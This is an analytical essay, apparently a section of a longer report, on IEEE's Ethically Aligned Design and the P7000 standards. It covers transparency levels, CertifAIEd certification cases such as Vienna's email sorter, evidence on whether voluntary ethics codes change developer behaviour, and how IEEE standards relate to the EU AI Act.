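An assessment gives a level for each group rather than one overall score, because a system can do well for one group and badly for another. Suppose the robot reaches level 3 for users but keeps no log, and it knocks a resident over. The resident can ask it why it moved, but the investigator has no sensor readings to check the answer against. A buyer can also use the levels to set requirements in advance, such as level 3 for users and a suitable log for investigators. Under the standard, the people specifying the system decide how much transparency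 each group needs.

The levels make it easy to test whether a robot can explain itself, but testing whether the explanation is true is harder. IEEE 7001 defines transparent information as honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour. If a language model generates the robot's explanation, a tester can use a log to confirm that the pill box was closed, but not that this was why the robot spoke. The standard improves on the First Edition but does not solve the problem of false explanations.

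### Empathy and ethics oversight

The P7000 series has kept growing since 2019. IEEE 7014-2024 covers systems with "emulated empathy", which detect people's emotions, respond to them or simulate emotions. The First Edition's chapter on affective computing had already warned against systems that harm people by "amplifying or dampening human emotional experience".

In 2026 IEEE added 7014.1, which covers general-purpose AI in the role of a partner, such as a chatbot that someone treats as a friend or coach even if it wasn't designed as a companion. It is a recommended practice, like IEEE 7010, and not a full standard like IEEE 7014.

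Three other projects, all still in development in July 2026, deal with the organisation behind the system. P7999 covers building ethics oversight into an organisation's AI projects, P7999.1 covers the qualifications of the people who do this work, and P7999.2 covers certifying organisations. If IEEE finishes P7999.2, it could address a weakness of product certificates, which give little information about how a company treats its other products.

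### What a CertifAIEd certificate shows

CertifAIEd began in 2018 as the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. Its four sets of criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. None is specifically for well-being, although the First Edition made well-being a primary measure of success.

The process has four phases, which IEEE describes in IEEE's guide for developers:

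1. The developer and an authorised assessor agree on what the product does, whom it affects and what the assessment will cover.
2. They consider how the product could support or undermine each of 26 ethical values, such as dignity and trust. The resulting risk profile determines which sets of criteria apply.
3. The developer collects evidence for each criterion in a document called a Case for Ethics. The assessor comments on the evidence and helps the developer to improve it.
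4. An authorised certifier reviews the file independently. If it passes, the product receives a certificate and a place in a public registry.

A certificate thus shows that someone other than the assessor examined evidence about one product and found it adequate against the chosen criteria. It does not cover the rest of the company, and it may not cover all four subjects. Most of the evidence IEEE describes is the developer's own documents, such as design diagrams, screenshots and meeting minutes. These can show that a company has a complaints procedure, but not whether the product leaves its users better off. IEEE also advertises the programme as demonstrating "compliance with regulatory mandates", but an ethics certificate does not by itself prove that a product is legal.

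IEEE listed about 300 authorised assessors in July 2026, from Brazil to South Korea, so there is plenty of capacity to assess products. Some of them helped to write the standards. Ali Hessami, who was vice-chair of the original certification programme, is a lead assessor, and so is Gerlinde Weger, who chaired the working group on bias. They know the subject well, but an outsider might want more distance between the people who write a scheme and those who apply it.

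Buyers should also check which mark a product carries, because licensed lead assessors can award an "Assessed with CertifAIEd" logo without full certification. The assessed company pays IEEE an annual fee, and IEEE offers it a later upgrade to the full certificate. Companies normally pay for their own certification, but this gives everyone involved a reason to want a favourable result.

### The Vienna email sorter

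The best-documented certificate belongs to Wiener Stadtwerke, a utility group owned by the City of Vienna. Its energy company received more than 1,000 customer emails a day, which an employee had to sort into about 15 categories. The group trained a system on several hundred thousand emails that staff had already sorted. Staff still read every email and decided how to handle it.

Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the group, described the assessment for IEEE in 2021. Five IEEE experts judged the risk low and chose accountability as the most relevant set of criteria. Because the risk was low, the group had to meet only 43 criteria from that set. Some were technical, such as analysing errors, while others concerned management, such as preserving human authority. The group submitted a 150-page file. The experts commented on each criterion, suggested improvements and recommended certification.

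Schabus's account of this completed case is unusually specific. It suggests that certification takes a lot of work, since even a low-risk email sorter needed a 150-page file. But Schabus worked for the company under assessment, and IEEE published his article. Slides from a 2022 event, published by Digital Austria (2022), confirm the length of the file and the kinds of evidence in it, but they are also by Schabus. Neither account reports whether certification changed the service for customers. One reader asked for the full report in a comment because the article did not list the 26 values or the 43 criteria.

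The experts assessed a single email sorter at a city-owned company, but IEEE (2021) announced the City of Vienna as "the first city worldwide" to earn the mark. The assessment did not cover the city's other uses of AI, such as those in schools or social services.

In October 2024 the German testing company TÜV SÜD issued its first certificate under IEEE's CertifAIEd scheme, to the Austrian logistics start-up Digicust, as reported in Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* (2024). This shows that an established testing company was willing to offer the scheme commercially, but it is not independent evidence that the scheme works, because TÜV SÜD sells the service.

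### Vienna's use of IEEE 7000

In a separate project, Vienna uses IEEE 7000 for mein.wien, its online portal for residents. The city planned to start two pilot projects in 2024 and has said it aims to obtain at least one certification against the standard.

The City of Vienna's *Digitale Agenda Wien 2030* (2025) reports that in October 2024 more than 15 of the city's experts, from fields including data protection, health and social affairs, spent three days analysing the portal. They identified about 200 "value constellations", which the city intended to translate into system requirements. By March 2025 Vienna had finished collecting concerns, but it reported no requirement comparable to the companion robot's 60-second deletion rule and no certificate.

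The city's account mentions no residents at the workshop, though the city may have consulted them separately. Their absence would matter because the standard relies on stakeholders to point out what the designers have missed. Data protection officers would probably think of privacy, but they might be less likely to notice that an older resident gives up on a form because she is afraid of pressing the wrong button.

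Other uses are less well documented. The Austrian training provider ibis acam has described applying value-based engineering to a roll-out of business software, and a European research project, FEASTS, used the method to examine the ethics of cultured meat. Austrian Standards, the national standards body, offers a "Value-based Engineering Ambassador" certificate, which shows that a person has learned the method but not that any product follows it. CEN-CENELEC's *Austrian Standards receives award for Digital Humanism* reports that the certificate won second place at an Austrian award ceremony.

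The concentration in Austria is probably due largely to Spiekermann's work in Vienna and the city's policy of "digital humanism". This suggests that a standard spreads more easily where someone teaches it and a public body wants to try it. None of these cases includes a published comparison of a product before and after the process, or with a similar product designed without it.

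## Was it too weak because nobody had to follow it?

The criticism is largely fair. *Ethically Aligned Design* was voluntary, so a company under commercial pressure had little reason to act on it. But making it compulsory would not have solved the problem, because many of its principles were too broad to enforce. The narrower standards that grew out of it had a better chance of becoming binding, although in mid-2026 none of them was among the main European standards for the EU's AI Act.

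### What kind of document it is

The front page of the First Edition carries a notice that its views are the authors' own and "do not necessarily reflect the official policy or position" of IEEE or of the authors' institutions. IEEE disclaims liability in the closing pages for any damage from applying the recommendations. It also tells organisations and individuals that they may adopt parts of the work "at their discretion at any time".

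The Standards Association's Board of Governors nevertheless endorsed the text and offered it to businesses, governments and the public for "consideration and guidance". The endorsement is compatible with the disclaimer because the Board recommended the work as useful without making each recommendation IEEE policy.

*Ethically Aligned Design* is therefore not a standard, though it is easy to confuse with the P7000 series. The Initiative's own committees wrote the report's chapters, and the P7000 working groups wrote separate standards. Downes (2018), in *Review of Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of slides on Version 2, mistakenly presented the working groups as committees that each contributed to the report.

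Seven of the eight General Principles in "Ethically Aligned Design" use the word "shall", but that does not create a duty. In an IEEE standard, "shall" marks what someone must do to conform, and it binds only those who claim or agree to conform. The sentence introducing the principles uses only "should be guided by", and the transparency principle also uses "should".

Companies did not sign the document either. It names individual contributors, and the notice on the front page separates their views from their employers'. Intel staff sent comments on Version 2, but this did not commit Intel to following it. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), a comparison of 21 guidelines, obscures this by grouping the document with corporate policies under the label "industry".

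Finally, the 2016 draft differs from the 2019 First Edition in length and coverage. By Hagendorff's count, the draft has about 41,000 words and covers 14 of the 22 issues he tracked, while the First Edition has about 108,000 words and covers 18. He calls them the "first and second version", although the 2019 text was the third. He also writes that none of the 21 guidelines discusses existential threats or the danger of a malevolent AGI, which overlooks the 2016 draft's section on the safety of AGI and superintelligence.

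### What readers valued

Hagendorff's figures support the praise for the document's breadth, since no other guideline in his comparison covers more than 14 issues. Only the two IEEE texts discuss cultural differences in design, which suggests that the attention to Buddhist, Ubuntu and Shinto ethics was unusual. The First Edition is also one of only two texts that discuss protecting whistleblowers. These counts don't measure how well the contributors covered each subject.

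Readers disagree about how practical *Ethically Aligned Design* is. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, complains that AI ethics initiatives rarely offer technical definitions or explanations, and names it as an exception. Hagendorff lists the First Edition as having no notes on technical implementation. That is defensible if only code or algorithms count, but too harsh if design features count too, because the text describes secure logs for accident investigators and lists what a register of systems should record.

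The drafting was open to outsiders, including campaigners. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and ARTICLE 19, which work on digital rights and free expression, commented on Version 2. Privacy International, another campaign group, sent a *Submission to the IEEE Global Initiative*. In IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*, the collected comments on Version 2, the human resources specialist Karen Rivoire welcomed the central place of well-being in "a new definition of progress". Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer at Thomson Reuters, applauded IEEE for addressing human rights, transparency and verifiability.

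Other praise comes from people with a stake in the work. Winfield co-chaired one of its committees, and the Board was commending its own association's programme. The First Edition calls itself a "one-of-a-kind treatise" in its opening chapter.

### The case against guidelines without enforcement

Nippoldt applauded but also warned that "trusting self-regulation has never been wise." He pointed to banking, car manufacturing, pharmaceuticals and tobacco, and asked IEEE to recommend unbiased checks by third parties. Another commenter, the engineer Emil Vlad, blamed managers more than engineers. He argued that competition makes managers short-sighted about schedules and costs, so the law should make companies pay for harm to health, safety and the environment.

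Suppose two firms make companion robots for older people. One follows the First Edition, interviews residents and delays its launch to fix what it finds. The other skips all this and sells a cheaper robot six months earlier. If buyers can't see the difference, the careful firm loses sales. Voluntary guidance then has the least effect on the firms that most need it, and it can put those that follow it at a disadvantage.

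Hagendorff asks whether ethics guidelines affect decisions about AI and answers, "No, most often not." He adds that they can do harm, because companies use them to persuade legislators that self-governance is enough. His example is the Partnership on AI, an association that includes Amazon, Facebook and Google. This criticism applies less to the First Edition, whose contributors asked governments to regulate for public safety and wanted rules to ensure effective human control. A company could still cite the text as proof of good intentions while opposing such rules.

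Mittelstadt compares AI with medicine, where broad ethical principles have had real influence. Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a legal duty to act in the patient's interest. They also have long-established norms, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and boards that can take away their licence. AI developers have little of this. IEEE can expel a member, but someone who needs no licence to write software can keep working. Members cannot even be expelled for ignoring *Ethically Aligned Design*, because it is not a code of conduct for members.

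Mittelstadt also argues that agreement on words such as "fairness" and "dignity" hides disagreement about what they require. This problem would remain even if the principles were law. Suppose a legislature enacted the principle that creators "shall guard against all potential misuses". Every maker would immediately be in breach, unless the courts gave the principle a narrower meaning. To enforce it fairly, someone would first have to decide which misuses count and how much protection is enough.

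Downes, then at Canada's National Research Council, questioned whether engineers' opinions on ethics are representative, whether people can reach a consensus on ethical values, and whether ethics consists of principles or rules. His slides do not discuss enforcement, but if he is right, a compulsory version would have imposed one profession's contested views on everyone else. Legislatures often make rules on contested questions too, but they have a democratic mandate that IEEE's volunteers lacked.

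Downes also feared that Version 2 shifted responsibility from designers to machines. The First Edition largely answers this by treating systems as property in law and calling for a register of who is legally responsible for each one.

Rivoire opposed more oversight outright. She wrote that governance should empower individuals, not create "watchdogs and bodies", and that a page of questions would change behaviour more than a full report.

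### Do ethics codes change what developers do?

The best-known test of a code of ethics with software developers found no effect on their ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, studied the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

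Participants imagined that they had just become lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told 90 of them that strong ethical standards were the backbone of its culture. They told the other 78 that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then chose one of two actions, or "unsure", in each of 11 dilemmas about such things as collecting user data and reporting problems.

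The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the dilemmas, for either students or professionals. Some dilemmas left little room for improvement. When the choice was between taking data home on a personal drive and staying late at work, 32 of the 34 students without the code stayed late, as did 27 of the 29 with it.

Other results are less clear. On collecting user data, 52% of the students with the code chose one of the two options, compared with 35% of those without. With about 30 people in each group, a gap that large could easily be due to chance, but the study could also have missed a real effect. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might give significant results. Hagendorff therefore goes too far in concluding that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero".

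The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal to ethics. It also used a questionnaire to measure what people said they would do, without pressure from a manager or deadline.

An incidental finding suggests that vivid cases may teach more than lists of principles. One dilemma was modelled on Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests. Nineteen students mentioned that scandal afterwards, and none of them had said they would build the cheating software. The other students were significantly more willing to build it. However, the researchers did not assign knowledge of the scandal at random, so the 19 may have been more interested in ethics.

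Evidence from other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that helps explain the difference. It found that merely having a code had no discernible effect, but that codes did have an effect when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also concludes that guidelines alone don't change decisions, but it relies partly on the same ACM experiment.

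More recent work concerns workplace pressure rather than codes. In the developer survey in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 14 of the 22 respondents who prioritised release deadlines said that doing so interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who prioritised investors' expectations. The numbers are small, but they fit Vlad's account.

The ACM experiment is a reason to doubt that giving developers *Ethically Aligned Design* would change their decisions, but it can't show whether the whole project failed. The ACM code is a short statement of professional conduct, while the First Edition is far longer and also addresses companies and governments. No published experiment is known to have tested the First Edition or a design process such as IEEE 7000.

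### How voluntary guidance can become binding

Defenders of voluntary texts reply that others can give them force later. For example, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that a company's internal auditors compare a system with the company's declared principles before release. The comparison gives staff grounds to object to a launch, although managers can still overrule them.

A buyer has more power, because it can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a contract. Suppose a chain of care homes wants a robot that can explain its actions. Its contract could require level 3 for users under IEEE 7001, which a tester can check by asking the robot to explain its last action. A supplier whose robot failed would be in breach of contract. If the contract only required the robot to "be transparent", the two sides might argue for years about what that means. A city could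 set the same IEEE requirement for every bidder on a public contract. No published contract or tender is known to have used the IEEE standards in this way.

Companies choose whether to apply for certification. Wiener Stadtwerke had to meet 43 criteria to certify its email sorter, but a competitor that didn't want the certificate could have ignored them. Only a law could require every company to comply, and a law can refer to a standard by name. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) finds that voluntary adoption "limits enforceability" and suggests naming IEEE's standard on bias in national AI laws.

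### Did it influence the EU and OECD principles?

Guidance can also influence official principles, but the First Edition, published on 25 March 2019, probably came out too late to have a large effect. *From What to How* (2019) dates the ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group to April 2019 and the OECD's recommendation on AI to May. The 2016 and 2017 drafts were available much earlier, so they are more likely to have had an influence.

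People could have carried the Initiative's ideas to other bodies. Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi served on both the Initiative's executive committee and the Commission's expert group. The Initiative had also helped inspire the Council on Extended Intelligence, whose members included people from the OECD.

However, similar wording is weak evidence of influence. Mittelstadt notes that the expert group's four principles (respect for autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) closely resemble those of medical ethics, which are decades older. Well-being is also a common theme, and 15 of the 21 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed cover it or the related themes of sustainability and the common good. The drafts probably contributed to a discussion that many groups were having at the time, but nobody has shown that a particular EU or OECD principle came from them.

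### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Technical standards supply the detail, and the European standards bodies, led by CEN and CENELEC, draft these "harmonised" standards at the Commission's request. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standard remains voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to prove compliance in another way.

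IEEE documents have no such status of their own, but European drafters can borrow from them. In *AI Watch*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) assessed eight IEEE documents for the Joint Research Centre and identified three as highly valuable: IEEE 7000 and the drafts of IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7003. IEEE 7010, the document on well-being, was not among the three. The assessment was technical advice, not the Commission's official position.

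The table compares the findings with the European standards that Luxembourg's Portail Qualité listed in July 2026 in its data sheet *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026).

| Subject | Useful IEEE document | Limits found in 2023 | European standard in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | IEEE 7000 | Covers mainly early design; neutral about which values to protect | In draft |
| Transparency and human oversight | IEEE 7001 | Highest levels may be difficult to achieve in practice | In draft |
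| Record-keeping | IEEE 7001 | Needs general standards on logging alongside it | In draft |
| Bias | IEEE 7003 | Needs more on metrics and on later stages of a system's life | In draft |

IEEE 7000's neutrality is an obstacle for a regulator, because the AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights whatever a company prefers. Soler Garrido and colleagues therefore recommended building those priorities into any European version.

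They also thought parts of IEEE's certification criteria could help assessors check compliance with the Act, if IEEE made the evidence more concrete and objective. That would give the criteria a legal use that CertifAIEd lacks on its own.

None of the main standards on the Luxembourg list is an IEEE document. The drafters may have taken ideas or passages from IEEE's work, but you couldn't tell from the titles. One relevant European standard, EN 18286 on quality management for the AI Act, had already come out.

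*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has also postponed the Act's main high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and others to August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), a legal commentary that considers the Act too demanding, argues that the EU has only given itself more time. It will therefore be longer before the Act gives companies a strong reason to use any of these standards.

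The European process has its own weakness in transparency. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, calls for more openness about how the standards bodies work. The Initiative was more open, since it publicly posted the comments on its drafts. Openness is arguably more important for a text with legal force than for voluntary guidance.

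Any standard also has limits. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and require a judge's decision. For example, a recruitment system might pass every test for bias across thousands of applicants and still reject one woman because she took a career break when she had a child. A standard could require the employer to keep records of the decision, which would help her bring a case, but a court would still have to decide whether the employer had discriminated against her.
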